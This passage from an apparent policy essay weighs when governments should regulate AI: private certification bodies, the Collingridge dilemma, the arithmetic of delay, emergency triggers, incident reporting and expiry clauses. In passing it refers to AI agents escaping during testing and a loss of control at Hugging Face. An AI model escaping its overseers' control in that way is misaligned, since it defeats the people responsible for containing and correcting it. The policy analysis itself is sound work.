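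Leicht would have spent those years building up public testing bodies, which attract less opposition than regulation does. He accepts that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. Another weakness is that a testing body with no legal right to access models can lose that access, as the American block on foreign testing showed in 2026.

Other critics doubt that governments could enforce early rules. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that AI is fundamentally different from earlier technologies with military and civilian uses because it is hard to verify what developers are doing. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) adds that formal verification needs clear definitions and stable institutions, and that AI has neither yet. These are good reasons to delay a rule that nobody can check, but the definitions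 and institutions will not emerge during the delay unless somebody works on them.

### Private bodies instead of a regulator

Ball also objects to a single government regulator. He shares Stigler's worry that an industry can capture its regulator, and adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all press one AI regulator to hold back products that compete with them. He also doubts that Congress would fund the regulator adequately. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has often had support from both parties, yet he says it has not received the money it needs.

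He instead proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposes Google's version, in which one industry-backed organisation under federal oversight would set standards and verify voluntary audits. Google develops frontier models, so it has an interest in keeping the audits voluntary.

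A developer could opt out of such a system when oversight mattered most. Leicht argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that a company that believed it was about to change the world would have little reason to fear a later lawsuit. Ball's plan also needs the consent of the same veto players as creating a regulator would, because only a statute could give developers the legal protection.

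California has adopted a partial version in SB 813 and AB 1405. The state will give official credentials to "independent verification organizations". The laws regulate these auditors without requiring developers to hire them, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. An audit can still reduce a developer's legal liability. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives 9 September 2026 as the date Newsom signed the laws, while Crowell & Moring's account gives a date in October.

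Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he also gave experts two months to advise on stricter measures, including placing these auditors inside frontier companies. California may therefore make audits compulsory once there are enough qualified auditors.

### The Collingridge dilemma

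In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct later, rather than regulate everything early.

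Bommasani and colleagues give the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other, and researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial service, its insecure design was very hard to replace.

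The cost of that mistake is uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues write that it costs the United States millions of dollars a year, but they also put annual losses to consumers at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be at least $250 billion. Neither figure measures how much a safer design would have saved, or how much stricter rules would have slowed the internet's growth.

For AI, the dilemma is worst when a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy, because nobody can recall every copy. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But even when a model can be switched off, the industry may be richer and harder to regulate by the time a government wants to act.

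Early rules can also become hard to change. Ball told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that his big concern was locking in a poor arrangement. He holds this view even though, according to his interviewer, Wiblin, he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%.

Tobacco regulation supports his concern about lock-in. In 1966 the United States began requiring a one-line warning on cigarette packets, which the companies had lobbied for instead of a stronger measure. Bommasani and colleagues note that weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts. A weak federal AI law that limits how strict state rules can be could do the same.

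### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a rule costs 10, and a year's wait has a 30% chance of showing that it is unnecessary. Waiting then saves 3 on average. If the rule would prevent a harm of 100, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of that harm is below 3% a year. At 2%, the expected harm from a year without the rule is 2, which is less than the saving. At 4%, the expected harm is 4, so the government should act now.

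A one-year wait can easily turn into two if a coalition splits or a government falls. If the second year brings no new evidence, waiting still saves only 3 but exposes the public to the danger for twice as long, so the limit falls to 1.5%.

**When waiting pays under different assumptions**

| Assumption | Waiting pays only if the yearly chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| The wait lasts one year | 3% |
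| The wait lasts two years, and the second brings no new evidence | 1.5% |
| The wait lasts two years, and the second is as informative as the first | 2.55% |
| The wait lasts 29 months, as Britain's has so far, with no new evidence after the first year | 1.2% |
| The wait lasts one year, and the rule would prevent only half the harm | 6% |
| The wait lasts one year, and the harm is 1,000 | 0.3% |

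The case for waiting is weaker when a rule is easier to undo. In the example, the 10 is a single payment that the government cannot get back. If the rule instead cost 1 a year for ten years, and the government could repeal it as soon as it proved unnecessary, waiting a year would save at most 1, and the limit would be 1% or less.

Irreversible harm is harder to represent in this example. A society can recover from many losses of 100, but not from a catastrophe that kills most of its people, and no later rule could make up for it. The limit also shrinks as the harm grows, until it is a probability too small for anyone to estimate well. If one expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%, their estimates fall on either side of a 0.3% limit, so the government still can't tell whether to wait.

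The cost of 10 should also include benefits that the rule delays, such as new medicines. The example assumes that the government can still adopt the rule later. If waiting brings a 10% chance that the industry becomes strong enough to block the rule for ten more years, the expected time without the rule doubles from one year to two, and the limit falls to 1.5% again.

A government learns from waiting only if somebody collects the evidence. Tobacco companies, for example, knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. If developers hold most of the evidence about AI and don't have to share it, a government could wait a long time and learn little.

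### Preparing before the danger is clear

A government can do some of the political work early, so that fewer people have to agree when a danger appears.

**Five ways to shorten the delay**

| Preparation | Who must agree when the danger appears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft law kept ready | The same veto players as for any law, but they start with a finished text | Little scrutiny of a text that may be out of date |
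| Power that starts at a trigger | Whoever confirms that the trigger has occurred | False alarms, or a trigger that never operates |
| Broad law with details left to an agency | The agency, and the courts if someone sues | Less democratic control and a risk of capture |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Nobody | Unreported incidents, or too many trivial reports |
| Expiry date | All the veto players, if the rule is to survive | A useful rule may lapse |

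All five need some agreement in advance, and four of them need a law. Officials can prepare a draft bill without one.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend keeping draft treaties ready for an AI crisis. They advise drafters to settle the main duties early but build the text in sections, so that governments can adapt it to the crisis that happens. Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were willing to sign.

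Britain's Coronavirus Act drew on a bill that officials had drafted for a flu pandemic, and it became law in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. But the House of Commons completed all the bill's stages in one day, which left MPs little time to find mistakes. An AI bill drafted in 2023 could have passed just as quickly and still not covered agents that escape during testing.

### Powers that start at a trigger

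Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to have emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions. These powers could let a government demand data quickly and temporarily restrict how an AI system operates, and courts and legislators would be able to check for misuse. A caretaker government could use them because parliament would already have made the policy decision.

American banking law has had triggers of this kind since 1991. As a bank's capital falls past fixed levels, regulators must impose stricter limits on it. If the capital falls to 2% of assets, they must generally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days. But a trigger works only if it measures the right thing. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in 2023.

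AI triggers would probably produce many false alarms. Suppose two in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of dangerous models but flags 5% of safe ones. For every 100 models, it would flag an average of 1.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so only 27% of its alarms would be correct. Such an alarm would justify a brief pause for further tests, but not a permanent ban.

The power also needs to be easy to end. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American president can declare an emergency alone, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling Congress has needed either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to end it. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is a better model. Its emergency regulations lapse within seven days of going before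 parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if they do, although ministers can issue new ones.

### Details left to an agency

A legislature can set broad duties and let an agency write the detailed rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this kind of authority after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to put at least two of its own staff at every nuclear plant. It could do this without waiting for the House, the Senate and the president to agree on a new law. But agencies can be slow too. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire safety rules only in 1980.

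Computing thresholds are good candidates for this approach. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. In California, a state department recommends changes, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

In the United States, courts can still block an agency. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a broadly worded AI statute could lead to years of litigation. An agency also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory federal testing before release. Under that proposal, the testers could not block a release, and a developer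 could release its model if they missed their deadline, so a government could weaken the system by underfunding it.

### Compulsory incident reporting

Reporting is the best candidate for a first step, because it is relatively cheap and produces evidence for later rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would start with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports do not hide serious ones, and widen it as officials learn more.

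Ortega proposes a broader test for what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack the electricity grid, and then found someone using it that way, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

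Ortega takes much of this from older industries. American laboratories must report the escape of certain genetically engineered organisms from containment within 24 hours, even if nobody becomes ill. In 2024 a nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

His test rewards a developer for claiming as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. To prevent this, he suggests that the agency could review each case before release. His proposal also covers only models already released to the public, so it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. It would probably have missed the Medicare breach too, which came to light in a review of training and test runs. Under a 24-hour rule that covered such runs, Australia would have heard about the breach by 13 August, four weeks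 before OpenAI's email.

California's narrower definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap. In his September order, Newsom asks whether the state should widen the definition to include the kind of loss of control seen at Hugging Face. Starting with a narrow definition therefore works only if someone can update it quickly.

Reporting has other drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years. They also note that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. Keeping voluntary reports confidential, as aviation does, encourages people to file them but makes it harder for the public to hold a company responsible.

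### Expiry dates that force a review

An expiry date can help a law pass, because a sceptical party risks less by agreeing to it, and it also limits the lock-in that worries Ball. But it means that deadlock ends the law. If three veto players each have a 30% chance of refusing, as in the earlier example about Congress, a rule that needs renewal has a 34% chance of surviving. Without an expiry date, the rule would survive unless all three agreed to repeal it.

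The American ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" took effect in 1994 with a ten-year limit. Congress did not renew it, so it expired in 2004 without either chamber having to vote for repeal. An AI law with a time limit could lapse the same way under a divided government, regardless of the evidence by then.

A legislature can require a review of a rule but keep the rule in force until someone repeals it. It can also choose which part of a compromise expires. The Obernolte–Trahan draft set both its freeze on state laws and its duties for developers to expire. If it had set only the freeze to expire, deadlock in Congress would have left the duties in place and let the states add to them.
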